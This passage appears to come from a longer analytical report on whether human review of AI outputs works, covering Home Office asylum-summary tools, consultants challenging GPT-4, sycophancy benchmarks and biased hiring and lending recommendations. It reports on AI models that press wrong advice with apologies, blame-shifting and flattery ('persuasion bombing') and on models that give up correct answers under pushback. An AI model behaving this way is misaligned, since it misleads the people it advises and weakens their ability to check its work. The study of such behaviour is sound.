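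Caseworkers also complained that the summaries did not give references to the interview transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some said that they saved little time as a result. The policy tool did give references, and users said that it provided enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. Yet 79 per cent of its users were confident in its accuracy, about the same as the 77 per cent who, by implication, were fully confident in the summaries. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of references on confidence. References can also be useful without raising confidence, because they let doubtful readers check the source.

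### The rollout and what followed

All asylum caseworkers had the policy tool from July 2025. The Home Office planned to release the summarising tool in January 2026, but it went into use on 27 April. Earlier that month, an MP asked about the error rates of the asylum tools. A week before the launch, the minister then responsible gave the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 per cent in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026).

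In another answer, published the day after the launch, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that routine quality checks ask whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that no rule requires caseworkers to verify the AI's output against the original. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker may be required to read the transcript and allowed to read the summary without being required to compare them. Alsherif and Deen add that the Home Office has admitted not following the government's own AI Playbook, whose principles include meaningful human control.

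In the pilot, specialists had read every summary first. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports from official disclosures that 139 passed and 45 (22 per cent) failed. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of them, or 15 per cent of the original 203, failed the second review.

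Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. This may be right, but the two checks measured different things. In the pilot, specialists withdrew summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Under the new procedure, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The new check is therefore stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions.

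The group also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3 per cent of the summaries. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, that figure is based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases over the period, not a count of summaries. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, they imply a failure rate on first review of between 17 and 28 per cent, and that range would be almost the same whether the tool had written 7,000 summaries or 70,000. Despite the low percentage, the sample was therefore big enough to show that the tool has a serious problem, but checking it did not help applicants whose bad summaries were not included.

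Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even at a failure rate of 15 per cent, there must have been far more than seven bad summaries. Illingworth rightly says that people under-report through voluntary channels, and a caseworker who spots a mistake while reading the transcript may just ignore the summary. The Home Office therefore cannot conclude from the low number of reports that caseworkers are missing errors, and it still cannot answer the question that the pilot left open.

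Anna Turley, who replaced Norris in the summer, confirmed in August that testing of the policy tool had stopped. The Home Office plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That reason is odd, since the department already uses the software on real claims across the country. The independent inspector of borders and immigration may still examine the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while planning next year's inspections. The Home Office said that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

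Nobody has yet shown that the minutes the tools save on transcripts lead to quicker asylum decisions. EIN reports an Open Rights Group analysis which found that the Home Office made 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Staffing and the mix of claims may explain both changes, so they are not evidence that the summaries slowed decisions.

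### Does checking a summary mean redoing it?

Relins and Birks think that human review of this kind of work is "conceptually incoherent", a stronger claim than that people do it badly. To recognise an error in a summary, the caseworker has to know what a correct summary would contain. If she already knows, she did not need the tool; otherwise she must read the transcript closely, which is the work the tool was supposed to save her. They conclude that an organisation gains productivity from automated analysis only to the extent that it relaxes the human check.

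If the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were 32 per cent of the usual time, caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes over a transcript and those with it took about 49. A caseworker who read the transcript as before would still need 72 minutes, plus a few more for the summary, so those who took 49 must have been doing something differently. In the legal opinion for Open Rights Group, the barristers suspect that caseworkers are relying on the summaries to a material extent, since otherwise there would be little point in having them. Illingworth says that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record.

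This conclusion is a little too quick, because some of the 23 minutes may have been unnecessary. Caseworkers in the pilot said that the summary acted as a refresher. Someone returning to a case after several weeks might take twenty minutes to leaf through the transcript and remember what it is about before reading it properly. A summary could make that first step unnecessary even if she still read the transcript properly afterwards. People also read faster when they already know the outline of a story.

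But a caseworker who reads with the summary in mind will tend to slow down at the passages it mentioned and skim the rest, and so may miss important facts that it omitted. The pilot measured how long people took but not which pages they read, so it can't show how much of the time saving was harmless. The barristers recommend an audit trail that records whether caseworkers looked at the original material. This would help, although a caseworker can open a page without reading it.

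Relins and Birks are wrong about one large class of errors, false statements that a caseworker can look up. If a summary says that police detained the applicant in 2019 and gives a page number, the caseworker can turn to the page and find that it was 2021 without knowing anything else about the case. If the summary contained twenty such statements and each took a minute to look up, she could check them all in twenty minutes, still much less than 72 minutes. Adding references would therefore make false statements quick to find. It might also save more time overall, since caseworkers complained about having to search for the source. The Home Office's evaluation said that the designers could reconsider the decision to leave references out.

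References don't help with omissions. Suppose the applicant mentioned on page 38, while answering a question about her family, that police had come to her brother's house to look for her after she left the country. The summary leaves this out. Everything in it is true and every reference leads to the right page, but none leads to page 38. A caseworker who relied on the summary might refuse the claim because nothing suggested that the authorities were still interested in the applicant. To find the missing fact, the caseworker would have to read the transcript carefully, as Relins and Birks say.

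Omissions like this are a realistic worry. The legal opinion cites research from 2024 in which language models overlooked material in the middle of long texts and had trouble with what a speaker implied. Newer models are probably better at both. But when Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he no longer found outright errors, but the chatbots still left out information.

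The barristers suggest a tool that indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the applicant describes torture. An index could also miss a paragraph, but it would not contain an account of the applicant's story, so the caseworker would have to open the transcript to learn what the applicant said.

Another reply to Relins and Birks is that specialists can check a sample of summaries instead of every one. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can measure the accuracy of open-ended prose without an agreed standard. The Home Office has done so using a form with five criteria, and the result is informative, but the lack of an agreed standard is still a problem. The failure rate would change if omissions counted, and 26 of the 56 summaries that went to a second review did not fail it, which may mean that the specialists disagreed about what was acceptable. For a firmer standard,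 the Home Office could look up the facts that persuaded the judge when an applicant wins on appeal, and check whether the summary mentioned them. The department can use such samples to decide whether to keep the tool, but the results usually come too late for the people whose summaries were bad.

The Home Office could also have the AI list any points the caseworker had not dealt with, but only after she had read the transcript and drafted her decision. If the AI missed something, she would be no worse off than without it, and a false alarm would take her a minute to check. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges can already use Microsoft's Copilot in a similar way, to see whether a decision covers the matters raised in the evidence. Using AI this way in casework would probably improve decisions, but it would not save reading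 time.

It is therefore too strong to call all review of AI summaries "incoherent". If a summary has good references to the transcript, a caseworker can find false statements and still save time. But she can be confident of finding omissions only if she reads the transcript as carefully as she would have without the tool, and the law does not allow her to treat omissions as a minor kind of error.

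### The applicant's right to know and reply

The applicant can often spot an omission in the summary without studying the transcript, because she knows her own story and what she said about her brother. The difficulty that Relins and Birks describe therefore hardly applies to her, and her reading a one-page summary would take none of the caseworker's time. Yet although she is allowed to correct the record of her interview, as Illingworth notes, she is not allowed to see the summary of it.

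The legal opinion for Open Rights Group argues that this is probably unlawful. The barristers think fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is being used in their case and how, and to receive the summaries it produces. They also say data protection law entitles people to see and correct their personal data. They do not think the tools are unlawful in themselves. In their view, a caseworker who used a summary but also properly considered all the original material would be acting lawfully and, based on what they knew of the tools, would not be handing over her decision to a machine. The opinion was written for a campaign group, and a court might disagree with it.

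When the opinion came out in March 2026, a Home Office spokesperson replied that AI "will not decide asylum claims", according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. That is true, but the barristers had not disputed it. In a more relevant answer to a freedom of information request that the opinion quotes, the department said it would not tell applicants about the use of AI because the summary is an additional aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. Turley confirmed in August that applicants "are not specifically told".

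This position has some merit. Officials use many aids without announcing them, such as a colleague's notes or a search function, and nobody thinks an applicant should see them all. Showing her the summary would also create work. Somebody would have to translate it, and she might dispute every phrase or try to improve her account. She may not know which facts matter in law, so her corrections would be most useful if a lawyer helped her.

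But the Home Office's argument depends on caseworkers reading the transcript so thoroughly that the summary's faults make no difference. An applicant then loses little by not seeing the summary, but if her caseworker reads less thoroughly, she may lose her case because of a document she has never heard of. The Home Office has not shown how thoroughly caseworkers usually read the transcript, and the time saving gives some reason to suspect that they don't read it thoroughly enough. The comparison with a colleague's notes is also weaker than it looks, because a single tool summarises interviews for caseworkers throughout the asylum system. If it tends to leave out a certain kind of fact, many applicants will be affected in the same way.

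Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the AI, and thinks it should also cover whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it. Ji is mainly concerned with how AI shapes people's plans for their lives, but the point applies at least as strongly to someone whose life depends on an official's decision. Even if summaries made caseworkers slightly more accurate on average, an applicant who could not correct the summary about her would still have a legitimate complaint, because she is entitled to an answer about her own case.

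A refused applicant receives reasons and can usually appeal, which puts her in a better position than the humanities scholars whose letters concealed why they had lost their grants. If the refusal says that she never mentioned any continuing police interest, she can point to page 38. An omission is much harder to contest when it doesn't show in the reasons, for example if the caseworker found her story short on detail because the summary had left the detail out.

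Appeals are also slow. Eastern Eye reports that 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting in the spring of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. It also reports that immigration judges have been trained to use Copilot to summarise evidence and prepare for hearings, although their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. An applicant could therefore appeal against a decision based on one AI summary before a judge who had prepared with another. At a hearing, she or her lawyer can at least tell the judge about something the summary left out.

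Disclosure would achieve little if nobody acted on corrections. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, a watch list used at the border. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that in the system's first ten days staff sent 87 requests for corrections to a team that no longer had the power to make them. After the department set up a temporary way to report mistakes, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents and the department removed about 5,000 incorrect records. A workable procedure for asylum summaries might give the applicant's lawyer a week to send corrections and require the caseworker to answer them in the decision letter. That would take up some of the 23 minutes, but much less than a second full reading of the transcript.

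## Consultants who tried to check a language model's advice

Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice can question the chatbot, which is quicker than going back to the transcript, as an asylum caseworker must when she doubts an AI summary. Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg, Lifshitz, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani studied management consultants who did this with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 apologised, added more figures and repeated its advice, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". If this is common, a reviewer can work hard at checking an answer and still approve a bad one, and it is then unclear whether she used her own judgement or was just argued into agreeing.

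### How GPT-4 answered the consultants

The 72 consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT business school where Kellogg teaches, reports that the researchers logged every exchange, a total of 4,339 prompts. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells AI training, counts 132 attempts to validate an answer, in which consultants checked facts, exposed inconsistencies or disagreed.

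The researchers also sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included apologies that made an error sound minor, step-by-step calculations, and attempts to shift the blame, such as "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic included comparisons between brands and suspiciously precise figures. Appeals to emotion included praise ("You are correct in your assessment"), echoes of the consultant's wording, and talk of what "we" had achieved.

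An invented exchange shows how the replies escalated. GPT-4 recommends the menswear brand, and a consultant objects that its sales fell last year. GPT-4 responds with a long table of margins and market sizes and the same recommendation. She points out that a figure in the table does not match her spreadsheet. GPT-4 apologises, thanks her for her sharp eye, promises to be transparent and recommends menswear again. When she objects a third time, GPT-4 combines all three appeals by showing a careful recalculation, citing the brand's strong margins and telling her that "we" now have a convincing case for menswear to present to the client. None of the replies addresses the fall in sales.

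Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which is probably the size of the larger experiment from which the 72 came. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. If both are right, about seven in ten of the 244 may never have challenged it, and those who did averaged fewer than two attempts each. Failing to challenge the model may therefore be a more common problem than challenging it and being persuaded to back down.

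### Did GPT-4 persuade anyone?

The study analysed what GPT-4 wrote in conversations as they happened. It does not establish that the consultants' final recommendations got worse, which would take a comparison group, such as consultants whose model answered every challenge briefly and neutrally. Randazzo told Walsh that the human is persuaded, or "just simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. This is plausible, but a consultant could also have read the third table, remained unconvinced and recommended womenswear.

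*Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2025) also found that analyses written by GPT-4 affected the decisions of both amateurs and professionals. Newer models are more persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, in which AI moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that nobody has found evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. But a consultant who has asked a model for advice and must give her client an answer is much easier to reach than an uninterested voter.

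Downes (2026), a researcher on online learning, is sceptical of the whole idea. He suggests that GPT-4 did what people do when told to validate an answer, and that a business student might defend her work to a professor in the same way. This is a good objection to part of the evidence, because many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a model that responds with more justification has done what they asked. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been right to stand by its recommendation. Walsh reports that it pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but it is harder to judge whether an investment recommendation is wrong than to check arithmetic.

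Some of the replies may have been closer to manipulation than persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A table of real profit margins would be persuasion, but an apology that seems to concede the point, followed by the same recommendation, is closer to manipulation, even if nobody intended to deceive. The safest description is that GPT-4 repeated its answer at greater length and in a more ingratiating tone. Lifshitz goes further, saying that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness", but transcripts cannot show why a company built a model the way it did.

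### Newer models under challenge

Some models newer than GPT-4 have the opposite fault and abandon correct answers when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replied "You are wrong!" to models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 131 correct answers before the challenge and 49 after it, having abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones. A consultant who disputed its answer would usually have got it to back down, whether or not she was right. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 114, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers.

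A good model should accept correct challenges and resist wrong ones. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) tested this by attributing a made-up earlier answer to the model and then objecting to it. It scored each model separately for stubbornness (sticking to the planted answer when it should not have) and sycophancy (giving in to a bad objection). GPT-5 was the only model with low scores for both, with one exception.

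The way a user objects also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that objections with full reasoning led to more corrections than objections that only stated a different answer. Objections that expressed certainty were the most persuasive, but they had one of the worst correction rates, 17.1 per cent. So a consultant who explains why menswear sales matter is more likely to get a better answer than one who insists she is sure. However, any model may give way after enough argument. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers steered leading models into contradictions, and every model eventually abandoned or suspended claims it had first defended in the strongest terms. Newer models resisted social pressure better, but not arguments about evidence and knowledge.

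Some apparent stubbornness and sycophancy may come from cutting the model's reply short. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that, in most settings tested, small models given space to reason after a challenge corrected mistakes more often than they abandoned correct answers. With very short replies, the two tendencies rose and fell together.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports the results closest to persuasion bombing. Researchers challenged 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. Models developed in China maintained their claims in 76 per cent of cases, and those from the United States in 58 per cent. Both groups also validated the user in more than 80 per cent of cases. If the percentages cover the same replies, at least 58 per cent of the Chinese models' replies and 44 per cent of the American models' replies did both. The conversations were synthetic, and many of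 the claims may have deserved defending. Still, models since GPT-4 have continued to tell users they have a good point while leaving the answer unchanged.

That combination is confusing even when the model is right. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when models correct a user's false statement, they mix in affirmation, so the user may miss the correction. A consultant who had misread the spreadsheet might think GPT-4 agreed with her.

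Most of these tests used questions with a known answer, often multiple-choice ones, so they do not show how a current model would respond to a consultant with a business case. But the results differ so much between models that it is hard to accept Lifshitz's conclusion that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised".

### People who accepted wrong answers

The consultants at least objected to the model's advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do when nobody asks them to check anything, with the comparison group that the consultant study lacked. They ran three experiments in which about 1,370 people answered seven questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the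 ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. These participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 per cent of the time and wrong advice 80 per cent of the time.

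The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Those who worked alone got more than half the questions wrong. A better measure is how much less accurate people were with the chatbot than without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the first experiment and in the third, which tested incentives and feedback.

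| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment. People didn't open the chatbot on nearly half the questions, so the drop was probably nearly twice as large on the questions where they used it.

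Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. They distinguish it from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still thinking through. The experiments measured participants' answers, not their thinking, so some may have scrutinised the explanation and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a chatbot that is usually right can be sensible. Theirs was wrong about half the time, but participants in the first experiment got no feedback on their performance.

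People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, and confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. An organisation that lets its reviewers decide when to look more closely is therefore relying on their confidence, which is a weak signal of whether the chatbot is wrong.

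The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They did worse than people with unlimited time, with or without the chatbot's help, but followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent of the time, compared with 75). In the third, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

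This is encouraging, but incentives and feedback helped people even more when they had no chatbot. With a wrong chatbot, people given incentives and feedback still scored about 19 points below what they managed alone, compared with about 12 points below for the others. The difference between these gaps is uncertain because the figures without the chatbot come from a single question per person, but it would be wrong to conclude that motivated people escape the harm. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of money and feedback. Few organisations could supply the feedback, since a consultant may not learn for years, if ever, whether she recommended the right brand.

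People may also defer more to AI as they use it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

### Judgement when the answer argues back

A reviewer can be persuaded by a model's argument and still think for herself. Judges listen to barristers, and a manager who accepts a junior colleague's defence of her figures has exercised judgement if the defence was good. Models should be able to defend their answers too, because one that could never defend a correct answer would be a poor adviser.

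The reviewer's conclusion should depend on the merits of the case. One way to test this is to ask whether she would have recommended womenswear if the model had argued for womenswear just as fluently. If so, the model made the choice, not the reviewer. Shaw and Nave's first experiment in effect ran this test by randomising which answer the chatbot gave. Accuracy differed by almost 40 percentage points depending on that answer, so on nearly two questions in five, at least, it determined whether the person was right. The puzzles were short and the participants had little at stake, so consultants with a client to face might do better.

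A reviewer who challenges a human colleague's figures also learns from his response. If he stands by them after two challenges, he has risked his reputation on them, and she can reasonably become more confident in them. When a model repeats its answer, she should become more confident only if it repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model's recommendations are right 70 per cent of the time, and that when challenged it repeats 90 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The chance that a repeated answer is right is then 72 per cent, only slightly higher than before the challenge. If the model repeated just 30 per cent of its wrong answers, the chance would be 88 per cent.

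*Challenging the Evaluator* suggests that models are less likely to revise correct answers than incorrect ones, so a model's persistence is some evidence that it is right. But a consultant rarely knows how large the difference is for the model she is using. She cannot always rely on a model's admission of error either. Sonnet 4.5 gave up 71 per cent of its correct answers when told that it was wrong, so its admission of an error was hardly evidence that it had made one. Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because they may not be what produced the answer.

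A consultant who relies on questioning the chatbot in this way has made an effort to check its recommendation but learned little about it. She may sincerely believe that she tested the advice, which makes her less blameworthy than a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading. She is still responsible for what she tells the client, because she had the company's figures and could have checked the advice against them. If her firm told her that questioning the chatbot was the check, the firm shares the blame.

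### Checking outside the chat, or asking a second model

Randazzo and colleagues advise professionals to check the model's claims outside the chat. The consultant, for example, can open the spreadsheet and see what happened to menswear sales. The advice is sound, and checking a doubtful figure takes a minute or two. As with the asylum summaries, it works less well for finding what the model left out or for judging the overall recommendation, which she can check only by weighing the brands herself.

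If she still wants a model's opinion, she could start a new session and present the dispute as an evaluation task, as *Challenging the Evaluator* recommends. She could paste in the case for each brand and ask which is stronger, without saying which is hers. The new session wouldn't include the model's earlier answer or show which brand she prefers, so the model couldn't simply repeat itself or agree with her.

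The researchers also suggest training employees to recognise the persuasive tactics and asking the model for neutral, academic replies. Both take little effort, but neither helps a consultant judge whether the advice is right, because tone is not a reliable sign of correctness. Instructions to the model may also not work reliably. In *Room to Reconsider*, telling one small model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

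Their more ambitious proposal is a "judge agent", a second model that criticises the first one's output and raises counterpoints. Its main advantage is that it examines every output, including those nobody thought to question. That matters if most of the consultants never challenged GPT-4, and if people feel just as confident when the chatbot is wrong. A second look can also catch simple errors. Inc. Russia reports a University of Arizona study in which researchers asked seven models to reconsider false statements the models had earlier endorsed. Four corrected all their errors, but ChatGPT 3.5 corrected only 32 per cent.

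But a model told to find counterpoints will find some whether or not anything is wrong. In *Who Flips?* (2026), researchers had models write arguments for wrong answers, then used those arguments to challenge seven leading models that had answered correctly. A critic model could do the same by accident and lead the first model or the consultant to abandon a good recommendation. Two models trained on similar material may also miss the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendation is good.

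A judge agent's criticism is most useful when the consultant can check it. She can compare a claim that menswear sales fell with the spreadsheet row it cites, without trusting either model. If the criticism is only that the recommendation pays too little attention to long-term growth, she has a second fluent opinion to assess and still has to do the analysis. Randazzo and colleagues did not test whether judge agents improve final decisions. A consulting firm could test this by giving some teams a judge agent and others an extra hour with the spreadsheet, then comparing their recommendations on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

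## Recruiters and bank staff who review biased recommendations

A recruiter who suspects an AI of favouring men can't check a single recommendation for bias the way a consultant can check a sales figure in a spreadsheet, because such a bias, like the one in the artificial loan log described earlier, shows only across many cases. Yet employers and lenders often count on a human reviewer to protect applicants from discrimination, and EU law requires human oversight of these systems partly for that reason.

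The evidence that reviewers correct biased recommendations is mixed. In two experiments, biased recommendations made people's choices more biased, but recruiters at a Danish job portal improved on the list their AI gave them.

### The European Commission's experiment

The largest study of professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They used a random forest, a conventional statistical model that combines many decision trees, rather than generative AI, and it produced grades instead of prose. A language model that argued for its recommendations might have had more influence.

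The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how well each applicant had done. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and came to favour men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

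Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Ignoring the advice also cost them money. Bankers without AI got back an average of 109 units per loan of 100, while following the generic AI would have returned 120 and following the fair AI 115. These figures probably overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had trained it on the same applicants it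 was grading. But the professionals' own choices were not significantly better than picking at random.

The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men, most clearly among male participants. The generic AI also led people to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not remove the bias that German participants already had against Italians. A weak influence can have these effects because it pushes in the same direction every time, while people's reasons for ignoring it probably vary from case to case.

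In their conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. They are right that the reviewers did not remove the AI's bias, and the reviewers' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. However, the study compared people who had AI with people who did not, and a more natural test of whether reviewers protect applicants is to compare them with an AI that decides alone. The generic AI strongly favoured men, so professionals who rejected nearly half of its firmest recommendations must have reduced the effect of its bias considerably. They chose almost at random, though, which would weaken the effect of good advice just as much.

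The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. In their own role, they said they mainly valued the ability to judge an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which they did not trust an AI to assess. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

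Thirteen volunteers may not be typical, but their attitude matters because following the discriminatory AI in the experiment would have earned participants more than following the fair one. A reviewer who put her employer's profits first would therefore have had a reason to discriminate. An employer that wants reviewers to reject profitable discrimination has to tell them so. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends guidelines of this kind, and data that shows decision makers their own possible biases.

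### Choosing between equally good CVs

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited participants online, so most were not professional recruiters. The analysis covered 1,526 decisions by 528 participants. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. All five candidates were men. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

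The recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the moderate levels of bias on tests of three real language models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager. Because participants chose three people, anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose mostly white or mostly non-white candidates.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured white candidates (%) | People chose mostly white candidates (%) |
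|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Strongly favoured white candidates | 100 | 90 |
| Moderately favoured the others | 26 | 25 |
| Strongly favoured the others | 0 | 9 |

In the 90 per cent figure, "mostly white" means two white candidates and one other. This implies that each white candidate had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others about 55 per cent, compared with roughly 75 per cent for everyone when there was no AI. The 90 per cent figure can make the other candidates' loss look larger than it was, but it was still serious for a candidate who was just as well qualified.

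The design probably encouraged people to follow the AI. When four candidates are equally good and time is short, a recommendation is an easy way to break the tie, and following it makes the choice no worse for the employer. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in several ways, and they knew whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, which may explain why they complied so much less. But real recruiters often have more good applicants than interview slots, and may then behave more like the Americans.

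Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the CVs. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes the effect as a 13 per cent drop in bias. The figure means that people who took the test first tended to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13 per cent more often. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the test is promising enough to study further but unproven as a remedy.

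Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still sometimes swayed by them. Their choices changed by only about 4 percentage points when the AI strongly favoured white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status jobs, but by about 49 points when it had the opposite bias. They may have recognised and resisted a familiar stereotype but missed a bias they did not expect.

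*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested simpler interventions in another experiment on selecting job applicants. Telling people that the system could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking. Naming a recruiter as responsible may therefore give an employer someone to blame without making the recruiter check the recommendations more carefully.

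Wilson and her colleagues argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies calling for humans in the loop do not deal with this problem. They do not want to remove people from hiring, and the results from Denmark suggest that removing them would be a mistake.

### Recruiters and AI at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. When an employer advertises a vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contacts about 20 of them. Since 2023, an AI has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The AI scores how well the text of each CV matches the advertisement, so it is not generative either. The recruiter can use or ignore the list, and can still search the database either way.

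The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and 0.8 means a woman's chance of selection was 80 per cent of a man's.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| AI alone (top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
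| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.88 |

The combination did better than either the recruiters or the AI alone. Kaya and Bogers conclude that it is "more than the sum of its parts", and suggest that seeing the list improved the searches that followed. This may be true, but the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The ratio ranged across occupations from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care, so a different mix of vacancies could account for the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random selection of vacancies.

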